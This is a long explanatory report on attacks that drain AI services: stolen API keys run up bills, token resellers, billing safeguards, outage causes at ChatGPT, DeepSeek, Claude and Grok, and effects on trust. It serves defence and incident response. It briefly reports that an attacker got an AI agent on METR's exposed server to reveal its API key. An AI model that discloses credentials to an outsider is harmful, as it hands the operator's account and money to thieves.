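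Most thieves in Google's cases started with a stolen cloud credential, such as the key of an automated account. Others collected keys that programmers had left in public code, and checked them with requests too small to set off an alert. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a group, labeled UNC6993 by Google, that tried to create more keys inside the victims' accounts and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. It also describes a thief who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around rate limits, and watched the victim's billing page to follow the cost. A limit on the whole billing account could have stopped this thief, but a limit on each key or account would not have.

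Google's figures come from companies that called in Mandiant, so they probably over-represent large losses, and they don't show how often such thefts happen. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), a Google adviser says the company saw only a few cases at the start of the year and now sees a whole trade. The clearest sign of growth is that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026.

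### Whether anyone meant to cause the bill

In its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that Cost Harvesting was the most common impact technique from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue in the year to June 2026. CrowdStrike and MITRE both define the technique by an intention to cause financial harm, so the finding may suggest that deliberate harm is common. But impact techniques made up only 8% of the ATLAS techniques CrowdStrike observed, and that is a share of techniques, not of incidents or money lost.

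There is even less evidence of intent. After its definition, CrowdStrike mentions financially motivated groups that want access to companies' models, and the one case it describes in detail is a theft by a "likely financially motivated" attacker in May 2026. The attacker had a long-lived key to a company's cloud account. The first calls to the models failed, partly because the company had not submitted a form that the cloud provider required. The attacker then created a session with full administrator rights and probably used it to submit the form.

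Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the provider's rate limit cut the flow to a trickle. Most looked as if they came from many different customers, because they varied in length and used a wide range of models. The attacker also sent tiny requests to a single large model, apparently to check that the service still worked. Someone who only wanted to run up the bill would have had no customers to serve and little reason to check, so the case fits resale much better than sabotage.

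CrowdStrike may have seen sabotage in cases it didn't publish, but its published evidence supports only a claim of heavy use of stolen access, not of intent to harm. Nor does it establish that the bill in this case was large. Shivam notes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike gives no final sum. Many of the 200,000 requests also drew error messages, so the victim paid for fewer than 200,000 answers.

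### From $180 a month to $82,314 in two days

Three developers in Mexico usually paid Google about $180 a month. On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used their stolen API key to run up $82,314.44 in charges, mostly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro text and image models. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that even a third of that sum could have made their firm insolvent.

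The developers deleted the key, switched off Gemini, replaced their other credentials and turned on two-factor authentication. They also opened a support case and filed a report with the FBI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, a Google representative cited the company's "shared responsibility" terms and suggested that the charges would probably stand. One of the developers argued that Google should have frozen the account until somebody confirmed the spending. The press accounts end with the dispute unresolved and no reduction offered.

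How the thief got the key is also unclear. The developers deny having knowingly exposed it. A change that affected many Google customers may explain it. For years Google told website owners to put their Maps key in the public code of their pages, where it only identified the site. Later, if somebody switched Gemini on in the same project, the same type of key could also be used to call Gemini at the owner's expense, in many cases without the owner noticing the change. The security company Truffle Security found 2,863 active public keys that worked this way, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*.

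### Three weeks of theft that looked like work

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the opposite problem. The theft was large, but so was METR's normal use. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which held a key to METR's account for public models. A fault in the researcher's web application silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, probably by looking through lists of newly registered websites, and got one of the agents to reveal the key.

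Over the next three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR these credits for free, so METR received no bill and the developer bore the cost of the computation. METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its staff often run very large tests, which produce many odd error messages, so they had learned to ignore both.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show all users when the provider was turning requests away for exceeding the rate limit.
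- Free credits have no natural spending ceiling, and at the time nobody could set a limit on this type of key.

The theft came to about $28,600 a day. If an organisation normally spends $100,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $40,000, the extra spending is well within the normal variation on any single day. Even if the organisation knew its average exactly and its days were independent, it would need about 18 days of totals to see a rise of three standard errors.

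A faster method is to match use against planned work. Each large job gets its own key or label, and an alert goes off when use exceeds what the registered jobs account for. METR discovered the theft by making the same comparison by hand, when staff realised that the increase wasn't part of any evaluation. Researchers have to register their experiments for this method to work, and many will find that a nuisance. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and reduced the number of false alarms.

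Many companies have no baseline for normal AI use. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told the Financial Times that this is the best time for hackers to slip in unnoticed, because businesses are only starting to work out how much AI they will use.

### When the provider bears the loss

Resellers also get tokens without stealing anyone's key. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* summarises the developer Matt Lenhard's account of how they can sell at a tenth of the normal price. The simplest method is free-trial farming, in which a program opens many accounts and uses up the free credit on each. Another is to open an account that bills later and make sure the card no longer works when the bill arrives. In chargeback fraud, the customer pays a small sum, uses as much as possible and then has the bank reverse the payment. In each case, the provider does the computation without being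 paid for it.

Raising the cost of opening an account works better against resellers than against saboteurs, because resellers need a profit. If a new account comes with $5 of credit and the reseller charges a tenth of the normal price, the account brings in 50 cents. Opening accounts to resell their credit stops being profitable once each one costs more than 50 cents to open.

Chargebacks are harder to prevent, because they can come long after the provider has delivered the tokens. Smaller allowances for new accounts also reduce these losses, but a thief who steals an old customer's key gets that customer's higher limits.

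### Signals that arrive before the bill

A company that waits for its provider's billing data will usually be too late to stop an attack. The provider has to record each request, price it and add it to the account's total before it can compare the total with a budget and send an e-mail, which somebody then has to read. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a relative of the owner of a Brazilian tyre shop describes a theft of about $14,000 in June 2026. An automated warning came two hours after the attack, and the billing data came after ten hours. In a follow-up, the relative writes that a support agent couldn't see the incident because the data were about 32 hours behind.

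The table shows what such delays would cost in three of the cases, assuming that the thieves spent at a steady rate.

| Case | Total | Duration | Spent in 10 minutes | Spent in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in Mexico | $82,314 | 48 hours | $286 | $17,100 |
| METR | $600,000 in credits | 3 weeks | $198 | $11,900 |
| Jet Night's victim | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $21,000 | The whole bill |

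The theft from the developers in Mexico was easy to recognise because the thief spent at nearly 7,000 times their usual average rate of 25 cents an hour. A hard limit of $50 a day, checked against live use, would have stopped the thief within about two minutes.

Request counts are usually available sooner than costs, but they need to be compared with normal use. MSSP Alert quotes researchers at the security company Sysdig, who saw 80,000 calls in three hours and estimated the bill at $24,000 to $30,000. They also say one person can make 500 to 1,000 calls or more a day. A company with 100 such users would make 50,000 to 100,000 calls in an ordinary day, so the burst might not stand out in a daily total but would in an hourly one.

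Better signals come from the provider's request and administration logs.

| Signal | Where it appeared | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A request of a few tokens from an unfamiliar address | Thieves testing keys found in public code | A monitoring tool |
| First use of a model, region or type of output | The May 2026 case at CrowdStrike's customer | A developer trying something new |
| New keys, automated accounts or administrator sessions | UNC6993 and the thief who rotated accounts | A software update or a new colleague |
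| A burst of rejected requests | The May 2026 case | A bug in the company's own program |

A fifth signal is a gap between the provider's count of requests and the company's own. Many companies send all their model traffic through one program, which can log each request and calculate its price immediately. That program can't log requests made elsewhere with a stolen key, but the provider still counts them, so any requests that appear only in the provider's count were made outside the program. Honest staff who bypass the program will cause false alarms.

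None of these alerts stops a theft if nobody is awake to respond. One Google Cloud customer set a budget of A$10 (about US$7) and woke up to a bill of more than A$25,000. Mein-MMO's *Er ging ganz normal schlafen* explains that the budget only triggered a warning. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commentator who thinks every company should start with restricted permissions, a short list of allowed models and a kill switch that cuts off access. Restricting a key to the company's own network addresses and the one service it needs takes less work, and makes a copied key useless to most thieves.

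### Who pays under "shared responsibility"

Under the shared responsibility model, the provider secures its infrastructure, and the customer protects keys, passwords and applications. If a thief uses a valid key, the customer has to pay for that use by default. The argument for this rule is that only the customer can keep the key secret, and that a provider often can't tell a thief from a customer whose business has suddenly grown.

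The argument is weaker where the provider made the leak likely or raised the limit on the loss. In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026), Rod Danan, who runs the interview-preparation company Prentus, says he followed Google's instructions when he published his Maps key. His bill had never passed $50 a month, but in March he was charged $10,138 within minutes, almost all of it for video and image models he had never used. Google told Johnson that the vast majority of such incidents come from credentials that customers leaked by accident.

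Another customer had a limit of $250. Google can raise such a limit to $100,000 without asking the customer once an account is over a month old and has spent $1,000 in total, and it has said it will keep doing so. This helps growing businesses, but it also lets a thief run up a larger bill on the accounts of customers who have paid reliably for years.

Google at first refused Danan a refund, then reimbursed him and another customer after Johnson's article appeared. It also waived the bill of 25,672.86 Australian dollars for the customer with the 10-dollar budget, and the 9,800 already taken was credited back. Tom's Hardware reports that it took that customer several days to reach a person in customer support. In the forum thread *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer writes that Google approved a full adjustment of $19,522.33 after almost three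 months but hadn't yet paid it.

These customers went public, so their results may be better than average. Their cases suggest that a refund is possible but depends on persistence, and a small firm shouldn't count on getting one before its card payment is due. Providers can promise more. Weiss (2023), in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*, reported that Google made this offer to victims of cryptocurrency mining, an older way of making money from stolen cloud accounts.

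Spending controls have improved since the Mexican case. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 16 March Google introduced monthly spending caps for individual Gemini projects, something OpenAI and Anthropic already offered. Google's cap takes effect after about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. That delay would have cost the developers in Mexico about $300 and Jet Night's victim about $21,000. Google also says it now detects leaked keys and blocks them from Gemini. According to the Brazilian post, Google would fully enforce restrictions on older keys on 19 June.

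*Google Cloud Is Moving Accounts To Threshold Billing* (Lane, 2026) describes a change to threshold billing, in which a provider charges the customer each time spending reaches a set amount instead of waiting for the end of the month. This reduces what the provider can lose to customers who never pay. A victim of theft may get an earlier warning from the card charge, but the money also leaves sooner, and threshold billing does not replace a spending cap.

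### The first hour

An operator who sees unexplained spending should stop it before looking for the cause. While Danan spent five minutes searching for the source of a $3,000 charge, another $5,000 in charges arrived.

1. **Switch off model access for the whole project.** Cancelling one key isn't enough if the thief has made others. This also takes down the operator's own service, so a business that can't afford that should keep a spare project ready, with a separate key and a low cap.
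2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the request and administration logs, and copy any affected machine before wiping it, as METR did. The provider will want to know which key, addresses, models and times were involved.
3. **Remove whatever the thief added.** Look for new keys, accounts, administrator sessions and running machines. METR's attacker had installed a separate way back into the server, and one thief in Google's cases disguised an account as a billing tool.
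4. **Close the leak, then replace the keys.** If the new key goes onto the same exposed server or web page, the thief can take that one too.
5. **Report the theft to the provider as both a billing problem and a security incident.** Give the usual monthly spending and the time the unusual use began, and ask the provider to hold further card charges. The Brazilian customer dealt with three support agents in five days and had to start again with each, so a single written summary saves time.

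Disputing the charge with a bank can protect a firm's cash, but the firm may lose access to other services. After a billing error at Google in 2025, one developer who disputed a charge could no longer use Google's payment system for other services, according to PPC Land. A firm that depends on the same account for e-mail or advertising should first ask the provider to put the charge on hold, and check how long the bank allows for a dispute.

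Charges can keep appearing for a day or two after the theft has stopped, because billing data arrive late. To tell old charges from new ones, the operator should check the time of each request, not the time the charge appeared. If any request was made after the shutdown, the thief still has a way in.

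## Telling an attack from a fault or a surge in demand

When an AI service stops responding, users see the same error message whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a surge in demand. The operator has to tell them apart quickly because the remedies differ. Filtering traffic helps against a flood of malicious requests but turns away customers during a surge, and neither filters nor quotas will repair a faulty update. The causes are hard to distinguish even for the operator. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, traffic rose so fast that the team first took it for an attack, engineer Evan Morikawa recalled in a talk reported by The Stack.

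### ChatGPT, November 2023

OpenAI introduced a range of new features in the week of 7 November 2023. That day, ChatGPT and the company's API partly failed for about two and a half hours, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*. A larger outage followed the next morning, from about 5:54 to 7:46 Pacific time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of the new features was far exceeding expectations and warned of more instability, according to The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023).

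A third outage began around noon. According to the company's log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), OpenAI started investigating at 12:03 p.m. and announced a fix at 12:41, but the outages were continuing at 5:23 p.m. At 7:49 p.m. it blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". A DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack floods a service with traffic from many machines at once. OpenAI closed the incident at 1:21 p.m. on 9 November, just over 25 hours after it began.

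Altman's explanation and the later one are compatible, since a service that is already crowded takes a smaller flood to knock over.

At 3:05 p.m., a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for the attack on its Telegram channel, nearly five hours before OpenAI mentioned an attack. This timing slightly supports the group's claim, but the outage had already been public for three hours, so anyone who had noticed it could have claimed responsibility.

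Better evidence came in October 2024, when US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group. Krebs on Security (2024) lists OpenAI as a victim in November 2023 and reports that the government had seized the group's servers. The indictment is only an accusation, but it contradicts some early reporting. Kovacs, in *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*, had written that the group seemed to be linked to Russian hackers rather than Sudan. Investigators quoted by Stars and Stripes (2024) found no evidence that officials of any state were involved.

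How the attack worked matters more to an operator than who launched it. CrowdStrike, which helped the investigators, attributes the group's success to high-bandwidth rented servers, ways around anti-flood services, and skill at finding API addresses that fail when overwhelmed with requests. This describes flooding of carefully chosen targets. At the time, The Stack speculated that the attackers might have sent automated requests that clogged the memory of OpenAI's graphics processors, but its only evidence was the severity of the outage.

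### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, its app had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. That evening the service began to fail. On its status page, DeepSeek (2025) blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, though existing users could still log in. It gave no details and did not answer reporters' questions.

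Three Chinese security firms gave accounts of the cyberattacks on DeepSeek. TechTarget (2025) summarised the findings of NSFOCUS, which sells protection against traffic floods. XLab gave its account to the newspaper Global Times, which reported it in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* and *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). 360 gave its account in an article on Huanqiu.

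The firms describe two methods. In a reflection flood, the attacker sends small queries to public servers, such as those that keep computers' clocks accurate, and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. In an HTTP proxy attack, the attacker sends complete web requests through many intermediary machines so that they seem to come from many visitors.

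The table combines these accounts with DeepSeek's own log. The end date comes from IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025), a copy of that log. Times are in China Standard Time.

| Date and time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 3–13 January | Suspected proxy attacks on five days | XLab, in Global Times |
| 20–26 January | Mostly reflection floods | XLab, in Global Times |
| 27 January, midday | Large numbers of proxy requests begin | 360, in Huanqiu |
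| 27 January, 18:09 | Third flood in three days on the API's address | NSFOCUS, in TechTarget |
| 27 January, 21:33 | DeepSeek starts investigating | DeepSeek |
| 28 January, 00:19 | DeepSeek announces attacks and limits registrations | DeepSeek |
| 30 January | At least two botnets (networks of hijacked machines) join, and attack commands rise more than 100-fold | XLab, in Global Times |
| 31 January | DeepSeek reports a fix | IsDown |
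| 8 February | DeepSeek closes the incident | IsDown |

Three firms saw attacks, so DeepSeek almost certainly did not invent them. The attackers also persisted after DeepSeek moved its services to a new network address on 28 January, launching new floods that afternoon, according to NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025).

It is less certain whether the attacks caused the outage. The floods on the API lasted 35 minutes on average, and the one on 27 January started more than three hours before DeepSeek reported a problem. The proxy requests fit the timing better, and 360 says they disrupted the service by the early hours of 28 January. But XLab says they arrived on the 28th rather than the 27th, which would put most of them after the failure began.

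Limiting registrations is also an odd response to a reflection flood, because the attacker doesn't need an account. It makes more sense if the company had too many users, or if hostile requests targeted the sign-up page or came from new accounts.

Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media UK that DeepSeek might have been unable to handle its legitimate traffic and presented the failure as an attack. He had no inside information, but the amount of computation that reasoning requires makes this more plausible. In tests by Liu and colleagues, R1 wrote about 23 times as much for a competition problem as for a factual question, so millions of curious people trying it could fill DeepSeek's processors without meaning any harm.

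The most likely explanation is that real demand had used up most of DeepSeek's spare capacity and the attacks took the rest. Working out how much each contributed would require DeepSeek's logs. The public reports don't make clear whether the proxy requests contained prompts for the model or only loaded web pages.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026

*Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported on the morning of 3 September 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok were all down, but did not give a cause. The companies' own records point to a less dramatic explanation than a coordinated attack, though three rival services failing together can look like one at first.

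| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at the Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | Fix at 8:17 a.m. | A routing error |
| ChatGPT and Codex, second notice | 7:58 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | None stated |

The Claude times come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates. The times in the last row come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the causes and the time of the routing error. It describes OpenAI's second notice as a later episode, but the times overlap, so both notices may describe one outage.

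Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from the start of the routing error to Claude's recovery. OpenAI had announced a remedy by 8:50, so all three may have been badly impaired for closer to 67 minutes. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* relays a much later time for full recovery, 12:38 p.m., which doesn't match the companies' records.

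SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Claude and Grok failed within four minutes of each other, so a shared data centre could explain both failures, though neither company has confirmed this. ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and OpenAI's routing error is enough to explain that outage. People who switched to ChatGPT when the others failed may have added to its load, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

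Claude's failure was also uneven. Anthropic listed the affected models by name, and most had recovered while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still returning errors. A flood at the network's edge would normally disrupt every model behind it, so this pattern suggests a problem in the machines that serve particular models. Nobody publicly identified a DDoS attack as a shared cause. The lack of such a report is weak evidence on its own, but together with three specific, ordinary explanations it makes an attack unlikely.

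### Faults that look like attacks

OpenAI's write-ups of three other incidents in 2026 show how closely a fault can resemble an attack. On 4 March, API users had slow replies and errors for half an hour, as they would if the service were overloaded, but demand hadn't changed. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to its own scheduling system, which carried out a backlog of queued changes all at once and temporarily took many model servers out of service.

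The incident of 2 June looked even more like abuse. A configuration change made an internal program connect repeatedly to a shared system, which used up its capacity. Replies were slow to start because requests were held up before they reached a model. Meanwhile, Codex, the coding tool, rejected customers with error 429, the standard code for sending too many requests. According to OpenAI (2026), the system that counts requests had failed, so the software treated ordinary customers as if they had exceeded their limits.

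On 23 July, defences against attacks caused part of an outage at OpenAI. A maintenance error at the company's infrastructure provider cut network routes in one region at 7:44 a.m. Service had largely recovered by 11:16, but then the provider's automatic DDoS protection switched on in other regions and dropped traffic. Engineers had to get the protection lifted, and service didn't fully recover until 2:26 p.m. OpenAI (2026) doesn't say what triggered the protection. Customers' programs often resend failed requests all at once when a service returns, which can look much like a DDoS attack.

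All three began with a change to the infrastructure. An operator should therefore compare the start of an outage with the log of recent updates and maintenance, including the provider's, before looking for an attacker.

### What the operator's own figures can show

The most useful calculation separates the number of requests from the work each one needs. Suppose a service normally receives 1,000 requests a minute and writes 500 tokens in response to each.

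| What happens | Requests reaching the model per minute | Average output per request | Output needed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Users triple, or a flood of ordinary prompts triples the traffic | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500,000 |
| Attackers add 50 requests of 19,000 tokens | 1,050 | 1,381 | 1,450,000 |
| A network flood blocks 80% of users | 200 | 500 | 100,000 |
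| Half of the machines fail | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000, with half the capacity |

The request count and the tokens per request together distinguish flooding from costly-request attacks. The costly requests nearly triple the work but raise the request count by only 5%, so a dashboard that shows only requests would look normal. In a network flood, the processors become less busy because fewer prompts get through. A flood of ordinary prompts looks like a surge in demand in all of these columns.

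The median **output length** can look normal during an attack, so operators need other measures too. In the costly-request case, the median reply is still about 500 tokens, but fewer than 5% of requests produce 66% of the output. The share of replies that end at the hard cap should also rise. Replies can also grow longer without an attack, because of a new model, a higher reasoning setting or a fault that loses the end-of-sequence token. If replies to the operator's own test questions have grown longer as well, the cause is a change in the model or its settings, not the users.

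**Memory use** shows that the servers are full but not why. Morikawa said that when OpenAI scaled ChatGPT, it could not rely on a simple processor reading and had to watch how much KV cache memory was in use. If memory fills while the request count stays flat, that suggests long prompts or long replies. If it fills in step with requests, the cause may be a surge in demand or a flood of prompts. Free memory during an outage points to the network, a login system or another part outside the model. Long replies may hardly delay other users while memory is free, so an attack can be under way before waiting times rise.

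**Error types** help locate the failure. Connections that time out before the service records a request suggest a network problem, and cut-off replies suggest long outputs. Error 429 should mean that a customer exceeded a quota, but the June incident shows that the operator needs to check a few rejected accounts. If those accounts had sent almost no requests, the limiter is broken.

New accounts arrive in large numbers during both a surge in demand and an attack that uses many identities, so their later behaviour is more informative than their number. Genuine newcomers ask about many different things, and many soon leave. Automated accounts are more likely to be active at similar hours and send requests of similar length, though a careful attacker can vary both.

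**Cost per user** reveals an attacker with few accounts. At the earlier prices, 50 costly requests a minute come to about $13,750 a day. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that is $13.75 a day each, compared with 12 cents for an ordinary user who sends 20 requests. With 100,000 accounts it falls to 14 cents, which looks normal, but the operator would notice the sudden increase in accounts unless the attacker had opened them gradually beforehand.

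A surge usually has a public cause. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage that happened while a campaign was urging people to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions and Claude was gaining new users. But publicity also attracts attackers, as DeepSeek's experience suggests, so a public cause doesn't rule out an attack at the same time.

While the cause is uncertain, lowering the cap on reply length is a fairly safe first step. It reduces the load on processors in both a surge and a costly-request attack, but it doesn't help against a network flood. It also cuts off some long answers to legitimate requests. Aggressive traffic filters are riskier because they can prolong a fault, as they did in July. Closing registrations protects existing users but turns away newcomers when the most people want to join.

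### Why costly requests may not appear in outage reports

Nobody has publicly traced any of these outages to requests designed to use a lot of computation. The closest claim is The Stack's speculation about ChatGPT in 2023. A case at a smaller service could easily have gone unnoticed.

The simplest explanation is that attackers seldom need requests that take heavy computation. A flood of traffic works against almost any website, and customers can buy one. Prosecutors say that Anonymous Sudan offered to shut down internet providers in a chosen country for $500 an hour. The group also wanted attention, and CrowdStrike reports that it posted links so followers could check that a victim's website was down. A slower chatbot or a larger bill would have drawn less attention. An attacker would also need a great many computation-heavy requests to affect a large provider.

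But the public record would probably miss many such attacks even if they were common. Security firms like XLab and NSFOCUS can observe floods from outside by watching botnets and the servers that attackers use for reflection, but they can't see how many tokens a victim's model generates. Only the operator can, and one who records just requests and errors would see an overloaded service with no obvious attacker. Readable puzzles make attacks even harder to identify, since nearly all of them got past the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested.

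An operator who recognises the attack has reasons to keep quiet. Explaining it publicly would let other attackers know that the method works, and customers usually accept "infrastructure issue" as an explanation. If the service scales up automatically, the attack may increase the bill without causing an outage that needs explaining. When a university's model server runs out of memory for an afternoon, somebody will probably restart it without checking whose prompts filled it.

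## Judging the effect on public trust

One argument for taking resource-drain attacks seriously is that they wear away public trust in AI. For that to be true, four things have to happen:

1. Attacks cause outages, delays, tighter limits or unexpected bills.
2. People notice.
3. They trust the service less, or AI in general.
4. They change what they do, for example by leaving.

The first step is well supported for small servers and stolen keys. There is little evidence for it at the big public services, since nobody has publicly traced an outage there to compute-heavy requests. Researchers can still study the later steps through ordinary failures, because a user who gets an error message rarely knows the cause.

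### Counting days of disruption

The most widely quoted figures on AI reliability come from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. The reports covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla counts a day as one of major disruption when a service receives more than ten times its median daily number of reports. The four AI services had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

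By this definition, Claude had a major disruption on 39 of 90 days, but that probably exaggerates the trouble at a fast-growing service, because the median covers the whole period. A service with ten times as many users will draw about ten times as many reports even if it fails no more often. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, and half of the 471 days had passed by late August, so the median is probably close to that summer's level of a few hundred reports a day. That puts the threshold at a few thousand. InfoCom's *Η Ookla καταγράφει αύξηση στις διακοπές λειτουργίας των εφαρμογών AI* (2026) gives Claude's median for March 2026 as 2,830 reports a day, so a fairly ordinary day that month may have come close to counting as a major disruption.

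The opposite happened with ChatGPT. It had the largest single spike of any AI service, with about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, yet its median fell from 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later. Copilot's worst day brought 12,028 reports, about 81 times its median. Roughly 1,500 reports in a day would therefore be a major disruption for Copilot but would hardly stand out for ChatGPT.

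Notebookcheck gives a milder picture, with roughly eight and 13 hours of downtime over 90 days for two leading services in 2026, or about 99.6% and 99.4% availability. The two measures cover different periods, and a status page records what the company admits, while Downdetector records how many people complained.

Neither measure identifies attacks. According to InfoCom, Ookla links Claude's pattern to growth in use, model releases, pressure on capacity and usage limits, but doesn't single out one cause. Claude's worst day, with 46,676 reports, came the day before a new model release. User reports can't identify the cause because, as ComSoc Tech Blog's *Ookla* explains, a failed prompt or a login loop looks the same to the user whether the fault lies in the app, the provider's routing, the cloud platform or the login system. Downdetector would also miss an attack that raised costs without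 disrupting the service.

### How many failures could be hostile

Internal records give better evidence of what causes incidents. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that serves AI models. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 20% were failures of infrastructure such as faulty machines. Microsoft's *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), however, found that infrastructure was the main cause. The two studies may separate software from infrastructure differently.

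The scheme that Ranganathan and colleagues used has four categories, none for hostile traffic. An attack that filled a server's memory would be classed as an engine failure, a category that includes exhausted resources, timeouts and KV cache errors. Some of the study's engine failures could therefore have been attacks, but it contains no evidence that any were. Public databases have the same limitation. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* lists the outages of September 2026 as an AI incident because users lost access, and describes them as malfunctions.

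### How people react to delay and failure

Moderate delays did little harm to trust in the best-controlled experiment. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people three writing or advice tasks and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply began. About 80% of those who waited 20 seconds noticed a delay. The average trust rating was between 5.8 and 6.2 out of 7 in every group, with no significant difference, and people sent about the same number of prompts in each group. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful, at 5.76 compared with 6.09 and 6.11 for the longer waits. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and about 14% suspected a technical problem.

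The delays in the experiment differed from those on an overloaded server. Each participant's delay stayed nearly constant, and the researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than a fifth longer than intended. In contrast, the memory attacks that Wang and colleagues ran made some users wait several minutes. The experiment's participants were also paid to finish, so they had little reason to give up.

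People seem to mind slow replies more when they can compare speeds. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual characters that replied at different speeds. Most said they would use the system with the fastest replies and rejected the slowest. Each of Tan's participants experienced only one speed. Someone who also has a faster rival service open can compare speeds, as the 54 people did.

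The closest controlled evidence on complete failures comes from robots. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on the robot or on a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the participant's stated confidence to give a score from −5 to 5. Scores fell by an average of 2.46 points after the robot froze, but rose by 1.60 when it froze and then finished the job in the same video, about the same as the 1.31 rise for a robot that never failed. Later successes restored confidence after every type of failure.

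A chatbot that stops responding resembles the frozen robot, and the experiment suggests that a brief outage does little lasting damage if the service then works. But nobody in the study had a deadline that depended on the robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that trust fell by about 20 points when a robot failed at delivering materials, and recovered only partly.

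These studies all measure confidence in one system. For trust in AI as a whole to fall, people would have to blame the technology for one company's outage. General surveys of trust in AI can't show whether they do, because responses also reflect worries about errors, jobs and privacy. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after an outage, along with people it didn't affect.

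### What people do when the service is gone

People who lose access to an AI service mostly wait, switch to another or struggle without it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea went without language models for four working days. They were frustrated, put tasks off and accepted lower standards in their own writing. One preferred switching between AI services to asking another person for help. They also came to see language models as unavoidable at work. The researchers chose people who depended on these tools, and the participants gave them up voluntarily, so the study shows how strong the dependence can be but not how common it is.

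When a country banned ChatGPT, the output of its novice software developers fell by 15.2%, according to *Beyond Code* (2025), and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced developers' output did not change significantly. A ban lasts far longer than an outage, but this one shows that losing access can harm users even if they don't trust AI any less.

Growth in use is the main evidence against the claim about trust. Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app in the last quarter of 2025 and more than 900 million by May 2026, and OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026, according to InfoCom. Gemini's growth spanned the quarter in which Ookla counted the most days of disruption. Outages may have affected trust, but they did not stop people from using these services.

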